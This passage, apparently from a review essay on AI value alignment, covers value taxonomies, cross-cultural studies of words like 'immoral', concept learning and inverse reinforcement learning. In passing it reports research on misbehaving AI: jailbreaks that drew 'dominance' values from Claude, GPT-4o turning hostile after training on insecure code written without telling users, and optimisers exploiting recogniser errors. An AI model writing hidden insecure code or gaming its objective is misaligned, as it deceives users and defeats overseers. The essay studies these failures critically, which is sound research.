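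Most of the difference between Schwartz's ten values and the several thousand listed by Huang and colleagues comes from how each team decided what to count and how finely to divide it. In one example Huang and colleagues use to illustrate their method, a user asks for shorter product titles for a shop that sells artificial food. The model listed clarity, conciseness and efficiency as the user's values. These may be normative considerations in a broad sense, but a wish for a shorter title is not a goal that transcends situations, so Schwartz would have no reason to count it.

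A defender of taxonomies could reply that the rule hardly matters if the list is complete, and Schwartz has some evidence that his is. Researchers in 18 countries added items they thought his survey might have missed, and analysis revealed no further basic values. But the researchers had assigned each new item to one of the ten values beforehand. The test also did not identify humility, which the survey already included under tradition, as a separate value. Schwartz and colleagues recognised it as one only later.

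Even a complete list of values would not settle conflicts between them. Suppose a woman asks an assistant whether to take a better job abroad or stay near her sick father. Schwartz's circle correctly predicts a conflict between achievement and benevolence, but it doesn't show which should come first. Average ratings are a poor way to decide. In the 2012 study, caring for people close to oneself averaged 5.41 on a six-point scale and achievement averaged 4.08, so an assistant that followed the averages would advise everyone facing this choice to stay. Schwartz treats the order of importance as varying from person to person. The assistant could ask the woman for her own ranking, but she might put benevolence first in general and still have good reason to go.

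Frequency is also a poor way to rank values, because a value that seldom comes up can still take priority when it does. "Helpfulness" was Claude's most common value, appearing in 23.4% of the conversations. But when users tried to get harmful content, Claude tended to resist and to express values such as "harm prevention", which were much rarer overall.

The most serious difficulty is that a taxonomy describes what people value, which may not be what should guide a machine. Schwartz's ten values include power, which covers dominance over other people, because some people want it. Huang and colleagues found rare cases of "dominance", "amorality" and "sexual exploitation" among the values Claude expressed. They called these values undesirable and reported possible jailbreaks, meaning ways around the model's safeguards, to Anthropic's safety teams. That was a sensible response, but the taxonomy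 lists these values in the same way as any other, so the researchers had to judge for themselves that they were undesirable.

According to Schwartz, people also adapt their priorities to their circumstances, usually coming to care more about values they can easily attain and less about values that are out of reach. For example, people whose jobs give them freedom of choice come to value self-direction more and conformity less. A system that acted on the priorities people report might therefore offer the least freedom to those who have had the least. This is close to Gabriel's worry about deprived people who learn to want little.

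A map of values also cannot resolve moral disagreements. More than 35,000 people in a European survey said how far they agreed that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. Those who prioritized tradition and conformity tended to disagree, while those who prioritized universalism and hedonism tended to agree. Researchers can use the circle to predict which side people will take, but it gives no reason to take either side.

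*Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment* derives its list from an argument instead of a survey. It proposes five values, which are survival, sustainable existence across generations, society, education and truth. It argues that if people chose the opposite of any of them, humanity would die out and nobody would be left to value anything. At best, this shows that human groups need a certain amount of each. The paper concedes that our ancestors got by with beliefs that were "true enough", and it gives no reason to want more truth than survival requires. It also accepts that developers would have to work out more specific principles before using the five values to judge a language model's answers.

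## How typical examples of values differ between cultures

Surveys such as Schwartz's measure how important people say a value is, but not which acts they have in mind. *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (Hanel, Maio and colleagues, 2018) cites evidence that Turkish people value equality as much as people in other European countries do, but support equality between men and women less strongly. An average score for "equality" would not show this difference. If a concept depends on its typical examples, people who use the same word for a value may have different concepts of it.

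However, people can hold the same concept and still give different examples because their circumstances differ. "Protecting the environment" may suggest saving water to someone in a dry region and recycling to someone in a rainy one, although each would accept the other's example.

People may also weigh the same features differently. Suppose people judge how immoral an act is by how harmful and how uncivilised it is. They all agree that killing scores 10 for harm and 3 for incivility, and that spitting in the street scores 2 and 9. Someone who weights harm at 0.8 and incivility at 0.2 gets totals of 8.6 for killing and 3.4 for spitting. Someone with the opposite weights gets 4.4 and 7.6, so spitting becomes the more typical immoral act.

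Differences between the lists may also come from translation. If a translator used a word closer to "ill-mannered" for "immoral", speakers of the two languages would list different acts even if they agreed about everything else.

### Examples of 23 values in three countries

Hanel and colleagues use the term "instantiations" for the concrete acts and situations that people give as examples of a value. They collected instantiations from 630 people, mostly students, in north-east Brazil, south-west India and south Wales. Each participant considered four of 23 values from Schwartz's survey and described situations in which each value mattered, including who was there and what those people did.

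Some answers reflected local conditions. Brazilians connected family security with electric fences, and success with passing a competitive entrance exam. Indians connected equality with caste. But people in the same country also differed a great deal. Only seven examples in Brazil and seven in Britain came from at least half of the people asked about the relevant value, and none did in India.

Hanel and colleagues also looked for examples that were at least 50 percentage points more common in one country than in another, and found two. Sixty-two percent of Brazilians mentioned putting rubbish in a bin as a way to protect the environment, compared with 3% of Indians. Fifty-seven percent of Britons gave art as an example of creativity, compared with 6% of Indians. Both gaps involve the Indian students, who answered in English although it was not the first language of most of them. The researchers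 struggled to interpret many of their answers and left India out of the next study. The study had only 30 to 40 people per value in each country, so it could also have missed smaller differences.

In the next study, 427 Brazilian and 250 British students saw examples and chose the value each one best promoted, from a list of six values and "don't know". For 86 of the 137 examples that both groups received, students in both countries clearly favoured the value for which the example had originally been given. British students matched saving water to protecting the environment, even though British people had seldom thought of that example themselves. This suggests that the two countries differ more over which examples are typical of a value than over which examples fit it at all.

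Hanel and colleagues describe an earlier British experiment in which people were more likely to apply the value of equality after thinking about a typical example of it than after thinking about an atypical one.

The matching task was fairly easy, because the researchers picked the five wrong answers at random from the other values. Someone without a detailed concept of the environment or obedience can still tell that recycling has more to do with the environment. Even so, the two groups disagreed sharply about a few examples.

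| Example | Most common choice in Brazil | Most common choice in Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Travelling | Pleasure, 84% | Freedom, 75% |
| Keeping a good work-life balance | Success, 73% | A varied life, 79% |
| Living your own life and not following the crowd | Self-discipline, 84% | Freedom, 83% |
| Customer service | Social justice, 61% | Helpfulness, 83% |

Brazilians may think that it takes self-control to ignore the crowd, or the Portuguese term for self-discipline may suggest governing oneself. The percentages fit either explanation.

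### "Immoral" in English and Chinese

Research on the word "immoral" has found the largest differences. In *Immorality East and West*, Buchtel, Guan and colleagues (2015) asked about 600 students in five cities to complete the sentence "That person is really immoral. For example, he/she…". They sorted the 1,259 answers into 46 categories and compared how often each occurred. Category frequencies correlated at .89 between Vancouver and Melbourne, but at only .07 between Vancouver and Shanghai. The most common answer was stealing in Vancouver and littering in Shanghai. Killing was among the ten most common answers in both Western cities, but Chinese students almost never mentioned it.

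Another 480 students sorted 26 of these acts into "immoral", "wrong, but immoral isn't the best word" and "not wrong at all". The table shows how many chose "immoral".

| Act | Canada and Australia | Hong Kong | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing a person | 81% | 75% | 42% |
| Stealing | 83% | 72% | 56% |
| Cheating on a spouse | 83% | 92% | 79% |
| Betraying a friend | 68% | 80% | 79% |
| Being disrespectful to parents | 30% | 59% | 74% |
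| Littering | 20% | 35% | 67% |
| Spitting in the street | 11% | 42% | 70% |

The Beijing students who did not call killing immoral (58%) all said that it was wrong but that "immoral" was not the best word for it. Buchtel and colleagues suggest that these students may have thought of killing as a matter for the law, and connect this with Confucian ethics, in which people cultivate good character through considerate everyday conduct.

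In a third study, 128 Americans and 315 mainland Chinese also rated how harmful and how uncivilised each act was. Among Americans, the share who called an act immoral had a correlation of .92 with its average harm rating. Among the Chinese, the correlation was .83 with incivility and only .27 with harm. The two groups largely agreed about which acts were harmful (.80), so different views of harm can't explain why they used "immoral" so differently.

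These groups seem to differ both in how much weight they give incivility and in which acts they consider uncivilised. Their incivility ratings correlated at only .14, whereas the invented example of killing and spitting assumed that people agree about both features and differ only in how they weight them.

Buchtel and colleagues see the results as evidence against the theory that harm is the template for all moral judgment. A defender could reply that the theory is about what people condemn, and that the Beijing students condemned killing without using this word. To answer this, a researcher would have to measure how seriously people take each act, whatever they call it.

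Much therefore depends on the translation. Buchtel and colleagues used *bu daode*, the usual dictionary equivalent of "immoral". When they asked 16 bilingual students in Hong Kong to translate the English word, 15 wrote *bu daode*. Another 31, given only two options, all chose it over a word closer to "evil". Students in Hong Kong also answered the first study in Chinese, and their examples resembled Melbourne's (.58) more than Shanghai's (.15). The choice of word alone cannot explain this pattern, unless people in Hong Kong use *bu daode* differently.

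Dranseika, Berniūnas and Silius (2018), in *Immorality and Bu Daode, Unculturedness and Bu Wenming*, confirm the pattern but doubt that "immoral" and *bu daode* are equivalent. They asked some American, Lithuanian and mainland Chinese participants to list at least five immoral acts, and others to list at least five uncultured acts (*bu wenming* in Chinese). Killing appeared on 82% of the American lists of immoral acts but on only one of the 57 Chinese lists, where the most common items were being loud, littering and spitting. In Chinese, seven of the ten most common immoral acts were also among the ten most common uncultured acts, compared with three in Lithuanian and one in English.

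*Bu daode* is therefore much closer in meaning to "uncultured" than "immoral" is. Dranseika and colleagues also asked people for examples of acts described by two other Chinese terms. For *bu hefa* (illegal), people most often listed stealing, rape and killing, much as Americans did for "immoral". For *bu lunli*, which describes acts that offend against proper human relations, they often mentioned disrespect for parents, adultery and incest. The English word "immoral" can cover all of these concerns, but none of the Chinese terms the researchers tested covers them in the same way.

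This makes the comparison of "immoral" and *bu daode* weaker evidence that Chinese and Western people disagree about what matters. Someone who lists spitting under *bu daode* and killing under *bu hefa* may rank the two acts just as a Canadian would. But translation probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Dranseika and colleagues report a separate study that described transgressions without using either word. In it, Chinese participants were more likely than Americans to treat breaches of convention as moral matters.

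### Good people and good lives

Vauclair, Wilson and Fischer (2014), in *Cultural Conceptions of Morality*, analysed how 415 students in Brazil, Germany, New Zealand and the Philippines described a moral person, and sorted the traits into 49 categories. Traits about justice and other people's welfare were common in all four countries. Students in Germany and New Zealand, the two more individualistic countries, more often gave traits about rights, while students in Brazil and the Philippines more often gave traits about duties.

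Vauclair and colleagues then assigned the same traits to Schwartz's ten values, and the order of importance became very similar in all four countries. They conclude that experts' categories can hide cultural differences. If, hypothetically, Germans mentioned tolerance and Filipinos mentioned respect, filing both under "concern for others" would make the two groups appear to agree. Very narrow categories would cause the opposite error by separating people who had used different words for the same thing. Sorting traits also takes judgment, and the two people who did it agreed only moderately (kappa = .48).

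In 2007, Smith, Türk Smith and Christopher compared ordinary people's prototypes of a good person in several cultures with experts' models. They proposed treating the traits people list as implicit values, and Vauclair and colleagues built on this. But a person can list obedience as part of being moral because everyone around her does, without caring much about it, so the proposal is reasonable only as a first guess.

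Wellbeing is a related case, since many people would count it as a human value. In *Chinese international students' conceptualizations of wellbeing*, Huang, Kern and Oades (2022) asked 123 Chinese students in Melbourne to list its components and rank their answers. The students mentioned good relationships most often (61%), followed by security (48%). Only about 5% mentioned meaning or purpose, which many academic theories of wellbeing include.

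The researchers conclude that the students' concept has a prototype structure, because some components were more central than others. But their measure of centrality partly depends on how often students mentioned a component. Components that a student had listed got up to 10 points from her, and those she had left out usually got less than one. For example, "speaking speed" got 7 points from the only student who mentioned it but averaged 0.7 overall.

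The study also had no comparison group, so it cannot show that Chinese students understand wellbeing differently from anyone else. About 15% of these students mentioned mental health, compared with 67% in an earlier study of Chinese international students. Since similar groups can differ this much, researchers need to repeat their work within a culture before they attribute a gap to culture.

### The case for a common core

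Evidence that cultures agree is at least as extensive as evidence that they differ. Hanel and colleagues report that people in more than 50 countries rank benevolence, universalism and self-direction highest among Schwartz's values, and tradition and power lowest. Most of the variation in how important individuals consider each value is between people in the same country, and country explains on average only 2 to 12% of it.

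Cultures also agree about particular acts. For 24 of the 26 acts in Buchtel and colleagues' research, no group most often answered "not wrong at all", even though some acts were on the list only because people in one city had mentioned them. The exceptions were talking and laughing loudly in public and having casual sex with many people, which Westerners most often considered not wrong at all. The share of people who called an act immoral was also similar across groups for several serious wrongs, such as cheating on a spouse and taking advantage of someone.

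*Lay Definitions of Happiness across Nations* adds some evidence from outside universities. Its 2,799 participants, adults living in cities in 12 countries, most often defined happiness as inner harmony and connection with other people. However, the researchers chose the countries through professional contacts, and India was the only one in Asia.

Someone who believes in a common core could attribute most of the reported differences to what comes to mind, since people tend to leave out what they take for granted. Indian students hardly mentioned saving water as a way to protect the environment, although it is part of daily life where they live. Chinese students may similarly have left killing off their lists because nobody needs to be told it is wrong. But this cannot fully explain the result for killing, because most of the Beijing students who saw it on a list still preferred another word.

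Someone who emphasises differences between cultures could reply that agreement about abstract values is easy to reach, since nearly everyone can endorse equality if each person decides what it requires. The Turkish results on gender equality support this reply because disagreement appears only when people consider a particular kind of equality. Similarly, people who agree that spitting and killing are both wrong may still disagree about how much effort a society should put into preventing each.

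Rankings can therefore show that people give similar importance to the same labels, but not that they would apply those labels to the same acts. Lists of examples show only what people think of first, which may differ from what they would accept on reflection. The best evidence would come from describing detailed cases without words such as "immoral", then asking people what someone should do and how serious it would be to do otherwise. Most of the studies described here also relied on students, and students from different countries may be more alike than older or less educated people from those countries.

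Cultures seem likely to share a core of typical values concerning serious betrayals and injuries, and the general importance of other people's welfare. The case that they differ is stronger for manners, sex, respect for parents and the balance between rights and duties. This is roughly the pattern we would expect on a family-resemblance account, although a vague definition could also produce it, as with basic needs.

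### Contested concepts and their exemplars

People who disagree about examples may be disputing one concept, or they may be using the same word for two different concepts. In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie offered a way to tell these cases apart. He described essentially contested concepts, such as art, democracy and social justice, whose proper use people argue about endlessly and with good reason.

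Such a concept is evaluative. Calling a country democratic, for example, credits it with an achievement. The achievement has several parts, which people can rank differently, and new circumstances can change what counts as achieving it. Each side also knows that others dispute its use of the word, and defends its use against theirs.

Two unrelated concepts with the same name could meet all these conditions, so Gallie added two more. Every side must trace its use of the concept back to an original exemplar whose authority they all accept, and their rivalry must plausibly help to preserve or develop what the exemplar achieved. By an exemplar he meant a public model, whereas in psychologists' exemplar models the word means a case in one person's memory. Gallie's exemplar can be imprecise. For democracy, he pointed to a long tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality.

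"Human values" easily meets the earlier conditions, but an original exemplar is hard to find. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 may be the best candidate, since governments with very different traditions appeal to it. It refers to human dignity, which courts in different countries interpret differently, as Hanel and colleagues note. Gallie's account allows for this, since he expected people to dispute how best to follow an exemplar. More seriously, the Declaration mainly lists what people may claim from their societies and says little about ambition, humility or friendship. Common summaries of "human values" in AI alignment, such as "helpful, honest, and harmless", also don't refer back to it.

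Without a shared exemplar, "human values" is probably not essentially contested in Gallie's full sense. But his requirement of a shared exemplar may be stricter than necessary. A Canadian and a Chinese student who both condemn betraying a friend and cheating on a spouse have some common ground for arguing about whether spitting is immoral, even if they trace their judgments to different traditions. Shared clear cases could partly replace an original exemplar, but someone would need to check that people share them.

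### Whose examples AI systems absorb

Developers who train a model on human judgments choose whose examples it learns from, whether or not they intend to. Most papers on value alignment don't specify which humans they mean, but the judgments must come from particular people, such as OpenAI's mostly English-speaking labelers.

Suppose a developer asks 100 people whether spitting in the street is immoral and trains a model to give the majority's answer. If 90 of them are Westerners and 10 are from Beijing, and they answer as Buchtel and colleagues' participants did, about 17 will say yes. If the proportions are reversed, about 64 will. The model would learn to answer no with the first group and yes with the second, and neither answer would show that some people disagreed.

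Translation could cause a similar problem. If a developer translated an instruction to avoid "immoral" acts into Chinese using *bu daode*, the emphasis might shift from serious harm towards public manners. Describing the acts themselves would be safer than relying on either word.

In *Which Humans?* (2023), the psychologist Mohammad Atari and colleagues compared answers from an OpenAI language model with those of people in many countries. The model's answers were most like those of people in rich Western societies, and the resemblance weakened with a country's cultural distance from the United States. OpenAI has long since replaced that model, so the result is poor evidence about current ones. The questions were also about attitudes and ways of thinking, so the answers don't show which acts a model treats as typical of a value.

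Researchers could test this by giving current models Buchtel and colleagues' tasks in English and Chinese and comparing the answers with those of people who speak each language. A model that listed killing first in both languages would probably have carried an English-speaking pattern over into Chinese. If it listed killing first in English but spitting first in Chinese, it would have learned how people use each word. Its developers would still have to decide which acts it should treat as serious when giving advice in either language.

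## Learning a concept of human values from examples

A developer who has decided whose judgments a system should learn from still has to get from their examples to a concept, and any finite set of examples fits many concepts. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached part of a rabbit", and more pointing would fit both. Machines make more ordinary mistakes of the same kind. *Concept Alignment* mentions an image classifier that attached the label "wolf" to the snow in the background of its training pictures.

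Besides the examples, a learner therefore needs a similarity space in which a wolf on grass is closer to a wolf on snow than a husky on snow is. It also needs an assumption about how someone chose the examples.

### How the choice of examples matters

The psychologists Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths worked out in 2001 how much the method of choosing matters. In their model, a learner considers several hypotheses about a concept's extension and gives each a prior probability. It then multiplies each prior by a likelihood, which is the probability of getting these examples if the hypothesis is true. If somebody draws n examples at random from the concept, a hypothesis h that covers |h| cases has the likelihood

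P(examples | h) = 1 / |h|^n

provided that h includes all the examples, and 0 if it doesn't. Smaller hypotheses get higher likelihoods, and their advantage grows with every example. This is the size principle.

Suppose a child is learning the word "dishonest", and her father gives three examples, all spoken lies. On a narrow hypothesis, the word covers only 10 acts, all spoken lies. On a broad one, it covers 100 acts that mislead people, including those 10 lies but also forged signatures and rigged scales. If the father drew his examples at random from dishonest acts, their likelihood is 1/1,000 on the narrow hypothesis and 1/1,000,000 on the broad one. With equal priors, the narrow hypothesis is then 1,000 times as probable as the broad one, because three acts drawn at random from the broad set are unlikely to all be spoken lies.

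But perhaps the father just comments on whatever the child does, and this week she told three lies. He didn't choose these acts for being dishonest, and he would call all three "dishonest" under either hypothesis, so the examples favour neither. Or perhaps he picks the most typical cases he can think of. If the same 10 spoken lies are the most typical under both hypotheses, the examples again favour neither.

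| How the father gets his examples | Likelihood, narrow | Likelihood, broad | Chance that forging a signature is dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from all dishonest acts | 1/1,000 | 1/1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| From whatever the child does | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| At random from the 10 most typical dishonest acts | 1/1,000 | 1/1,000 | 50% |

People who give examples of values probably often do something like the last of these. When Pölzler and Hannikainen asked people to name basic needs, most named food and water, and few named air. A learner that treated such a list as a random sample would become very confident in a concept that is much too narrow.

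People follow the size principle only loosely. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that they obeyed it more often when he made it explicit that the examples came from the category in question, but even then not consistently. A basic exemplar model doesn't follow it at all. The model adds up similarities to remembered cases, so a fourth spoken lie would make the forged signature look slightly more dishonest, whereas under random sampling the size principle makes it look less so. Hendrickson, Perfors and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size, number of categories and sampling assumptions*, say that the two kinds of model address closely related problems but make qualitatively different predictions.

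Developers of language models use more than one kind of example. They pay people to write good answers, and these writers try to produce examples that fit the concept of a good answer. Developers also have people compare answers that a model has already produced. These people judge examples they didn't produce, more like the father commenting on his child's week. Comparisons have an advantage that the table leaves out, because they also show which answers people reject. A single rejected answer can rule out a broad hypothesis, however many good answers fit it.

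What a model learns from an example can also depend on the reason given for it. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. On a selected set of unrelated questions, the resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. The experiment shows that developers can't predict what a model will learn by looking only at the behaviour in its examples, though it doesn't show that the model used anything like the size principle.

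### Similarities like people's

A learner that misjudges which things are similar can go wrong even with well-chosen examples. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) measured how much this matters. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office. People rated how moral each action was, from 0 to 100, and how similar the actions were to one another. The researchers also obtained similarity judgments from 20 language models. They asked four of the models directly, and for the other 16 they compared the lists of numbers each model uses to represent the descriptions.

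They then gave each model's similarities to a simple learning program that could not change them. In each of 1,000 rounds, the program chose one of ten actions and received a score close to people's average rating of it. These rounds used only 25 of the 50 actions. Afterwards, the program chose among the other 25 with no further feedback.

Programs whose similarities were closer to people's earned higher scores and chose fewer actions that people had rated below 50, both during learning and with the new actions. The same was true when the researchers replaced morality with other ratings, including honesty and fairness. For difficulty, however, human-like similarities made no significant difference with the new actions. Wynn and colleagues suspect that this is because difficulty varies so much from person to person. In a control experiment, the score was the number of characters in the description,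 and human-like similarities were not the best for learning it.

The mathematics shows which similarities matter most. Suppose the program knows the scores y₁ and y₂ of two actions, measured up or down from a neutral point, and a new action is equally similar to both. In a simplified case that Wynn and colleagues work through, its prediction for the new action is

ŷ = c(y₁ + y₂) / (1 + p)

where c is the new action's similarity to each known one, p is the similarity of the known ones to each other, and every action has a similarity of 1 to itself. Say that stealing sweets scores −30, stealing a bicycle scores −60, and the new action is keeping a lost wallet. With c = 0.6 and p = 0.5, the prediction is −36. If the program's value for c is too low by 0.4, it predicts −12 and treats keeping the wallet as a minor matter. If its value for p is too low by the same amount, it predicts −49, which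 is a smaller error. Misjudging how a new case relates to the known ones is worse than misjudging how the known ones relate to each other, and the results with the 20 language models agreed with this.

This is good evidence that similarities matter, but the test was easy. All 50 actions came from the justice section of a collection of moral examples, so the new actions were much like the old ones. The scores were averages over 20 people, all English-speaking internet users in the United States, although the study is about learning an individual's values. People's similarity judgments may also have partly reflected their moral judgments. Two thefts can seem alike partly because both are wrong, just as Verheyen and Peterson conceded that people may have weighed the moral considerations before judging two cases similar.

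### Learning from what people do

The programs in this experiment received ratings directly. A system that has to learn values from people's behaviour faces a further problem, because what they do also depends on how they understand their situation. In the family of methods called inverse reinforcement learning, the system observes someone's actions and infers the rewards she is pursuing, usually assuming that she knows what her actions will lead to and plans fairly well.

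Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, argue that this assumption can badly mislead the system. In their example, Alice wants coffee and strongly prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a closed courtyard that people can reach only through an unlocked building. Alice doesn't realise the building is unlocked, so she goes to the fast-food restaurant, and the system concludes that she prefers it.

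They propose inferring a person's rewards and her understanding of the situation together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system assigns equal probability to Alice preferring either place, and equal probability to her knowing or not knowing about the building. She then goes to the fast-food restaurant. This rules out only one of the four combinations, in which she prefers the bakery and knows how to reach it. She prefers fast food in two of the remaining three, so the probability that she does is 2/3. A system built on the assumption that she knew about the building would have given a probability of 1.

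Rane and colleagues also give a limit on how much worse a system can do if it ignores the person's understanding:

gap ≤ γR / (1 − γ)² × D

Here R is the largest possible reward, D measures how far the person's beliefs about the effects of actions are from the truth, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on later rewards relative to immediate ones. The multiplier γ / (1 − γ)² is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99. The same misunderstanding can therefore do much more damage in a task with long-term consequences, though the formula gives a worst case and the actual loss may be far smaller.

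They then compared two programs with 100 people. Everyone saw simulated travellers crossing three mazes with a pink goal and a yellow goal. Some travellers knew that they could walk through light-coloured gaps in the walls, and others treated the walls as solid. In the hardest case, the traveller preferred the pink goal but didn't know about the gaps, so she reached it in only one maze and went to the yellow goal in the other two. The program that inferred only rewards gave a high probability that she preferred yellow. The program that also inferred her understanding correctly identified her preference for pink, as did 70% of the people. In the other three cases, at least 98% of people were right.

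The human result shows that people can reason this way, but not that they usually do, since the instructions explained that some travellers might not notice the gaps. People's answers correlated at 0.97 with those of the second program and at 0.76 with those of the first, but with only four cases, that difference doesn't mean much. The argument about Alice is convincing without it, because someone who never applies for financial support may not know that she qualifies, and it would be a mistake to record her as an example of someone who values independence.

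### Is there a pattern to learn?

So far, the learner's problem has been to find the right pattern. Some philosophers doubt that moral judgments follow a pattern that anyone could describe in non-moral terms. Moral particularists, unlike moral generalists, think good moral judgment doesn't depend on principles.

Jonathan Dancy, the most prominent particularist, bases his case on holism about reasons, the view that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one situation may count against it in another, or not count at all. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), the fact that a remark would be funny can be a reason to make it, a reason to keep quiet or no reason either way. John McDowell adds that a good person knows what to do by having learned to see situations in a certain way, not by applying universal principles.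 He also argues that concepts such as courage are shapeless. *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2013) defines this as the claim that the actions to which a moral concept correctly applies have no natural feature in common.

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) that people learn moral words from a finite number of cases and go on to use them in new ones. If the cases had no descriptive pattern, they argued, nothing would carry over from the old cases to the new, so nobody could learn the words. They added that descriptive information guides moral judgment. In their example, we judge that someone acted wrongly when we learn that she broke a promise. We change our minds when we hear that she did it to save a life, then change them back when we hear that many more people died as a result.

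A rough calculation supports this reply. Suppose situations differ in ten yes-or-no features, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 kinds of situation, and a child has learned the right verdict for 100 of them. Particularists generally accept that two situations can't differ morally without differing in some other way, so each kind of situation has one correct verdict. But if the verdicts follow no pattern, she can't infer the other 924 from the 100 she knows and would have to learn each one separately. Real situations differ in far more than ten ways, so she would have many more verdicts to learn.

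Dancy answers this charge in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999). He describes it as resting on the claim that, because moral concepts come from experience of instances, the instances would have to be similar in ways only a generalist can accept. He rejects that inference. He has also suggested that artificial neural networks may help explain how someone could learn to classify situations without rules. A network can learn to sort cases when nobody has written a rule for it, but it couldn't sort new cases better than chance if they had no pattern in common with the old ones. Networks therefore support both Dancy's claim that a learner doesn't need principles and Jackson, Pettit and Smith's claim that the learner needs a pattern.

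Much of the dispute seems to depend on what sort of pattern each side has in mind. Children easily learn the word "game", although only overlapping similarities link games. If "shapeless" means only that fair acts share no one natural feature, then "game" is shapeless too, and shapeless concepts can be learned. If it means that fair acts aren't even linked by overlapping similarities, Jackson, Pettit and Smith have a strong case against the claim. Väyrynen argues in *Shapelessness in Context* that general factors not specific to evaluation can explain why no neutral description seems to capture what evaluative words apply to.

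Holism is a greater problem for some models of concepts than for others. A prototype that adds up weighted features gives each feature a fixed weight, so the feature always counts in the same direction, which Dancy denies. As the earlier example showed, such a prototype can't handle equal pay, which can make a division fair or unfair, but an exemplar model can. A set of principles with built-in exceptions can also handle features like this, which is why many generalists say that holism doesn't establish particularism. A generalist could state when funniness counts in favour of a remark and when it doesn't.

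Generalists such as Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge go further. They argue that a person of practical wisdom can judge reliably in a full range of new situations, and that she could do so only if a finite number of considerations interact in regular ways. One reply, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that moral wisdom is a wide-ranging skill that can still fail in utterly novel circumstances. This reply seems plausible, and it weakens the hope that a machine could learn from ordinary cases and then act well in extraordinary ones. The argument from learning shows that there is a pattern in the cases people learn from, but not that the pattern continues beyond them.

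### Far from the examples

Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrated this worry in his 2008 essay "Magical Categories". The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had proposed building a superintelligent machine that recognised happiness from people's faces, voices and body language and learned to promote it. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligence would recognise expressions better than any human, so it could certainly make distinctions that are trivial for people.

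People can easily tell a happy person from something merely shaped like a smile because they already know what they care about in a smile. A machine couldn't learn this distinction from photographs of smiling and frowning people, because both concepts would sort the photographs the same way. It would need another source of information.

Hibbard was right that machines can learn to tell a drawing of a face from a real one. But a machine that tries to produce whatever its recogniser scores highest can succeed by finding cases that the recogniser gets wrong. *Concept Alignment* describes how researchers could make image classifiers completely mislabel a picture by changing a few pixels in ways no person would notice. A classifier that is accurate on ordinary photographs can still have many such errors, which a system could find by searching for them. Even a perfect recogniser of real smiles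 wouldn't be enough, because a drug that kept everyone smiling would also score highly.

Scott Alexander describes a version of the problem that affects people as well as machines. In his 2018 essay *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, he treats our idea of happiness as a classifier that we built from training data, such as an unhappy prisoner and a happy millionaire. One person's classifier may be based on quality of life and another's on positive emotions. They agree about the prisoner and the millionaire, and may not discover that they differ until they consider someone who spends her life in bed, blissful on drugs.

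Alexander thinks the same is true of morality. He borrows two names from the writer Nassim Taleb. In Mediocristan, where cases resemble the training data, all the main moral systems give much the same answers because people built them to fit the same cases. In Extremistan, where cases are unlike the training data, their answers diverge. A utilitarian and a believer in individual rights both condemn robbery, but they may disagree completely about replacing humanity with a larger number of happier beings.

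If Alexander is right, a machine can fail on cases far from its examples even after learning exactly what people mean. It could learn "happiness" perfectly from everything people have said about ordinary lives and still have no answer for the woman in bed, because people's own concept doesn't supply one. More examples of ordinary lives wouldn't help. He may exaggerate the agreement about ordinary cases, since people disagree about everyday matters such as polite lies and respect for parents, but then the same problem can arise in ordinary cases too.

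A powerful optimiser makes the problem worse because it tends to move away from ordinary cases. A person who wants to make her friends happy chooses from things that people commonly do, such as cooking them dinner. A machine that searches every possible action for the highest score will often pick something strange, since extreme actions can get extreme scores.

### Staying close, or adding cases

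In 2016, Jessica Taylor and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed "conservative concepts" as one of several research problems. A system should pursue a goal only through clear, ordinary instances of it and avoid strange cases that technically qualify. In terms of the size principle, such a system would act on the narrow hypothesis even if the examples didn't favour it. If asked to make people smile, it would tell jokes instead of building molecular faces or giving people drugs.

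Staying close to the examples is sensible where mistakes are serious, but it depends on which dimensions the system uses to measure similarity. A molecular smiley face is far from every training example if size is one of those dimensions. But if the system rescales every picture to the same number of pixels, size information is lost and the molecular face may look like a very clear example of a smile. Staying close only helps if the system measures similarity roughly as people do, and Wynn and colleagues tested that only for actions that were already similar.

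A cautious machine would need a narrow concept of what it may do and a broad concept of what could be harmful. *Concept Alignment* attributes the death of a pedestrian hit by one of Uber's self-driving cars to the system's failure to understand that people cross roads away from crosswalks. Its concept of someone crossing a road was too close to the typical case. Even with both concepts, a cautious machine would refuse some good actions merely because they were new. A conservative concept of fair treatment trained on the practices of 1800 would have excluded giving women the vote.

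Another response is to collect more cases where there are few examples. In 2023, K. J. Kevin Feng and colleagues proposed that developers build case repositories, collections of cases with people's judgments about how an AI system should respond. They start with questions someone might ask an AI system and ask experts in the relevant field which features of a case matter. A language model then varies those features to write new cases, and members of the public judge and improve them. An AI system could use the judgments as a court uses precedents.

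For a question about medication, the variations might make the person asking a nurse, a parent or a teenager. Such variations address the problem of typical examples because they include cases that people wouldn't have thought to mention. They also show where people disagree, which a single principle can hide.

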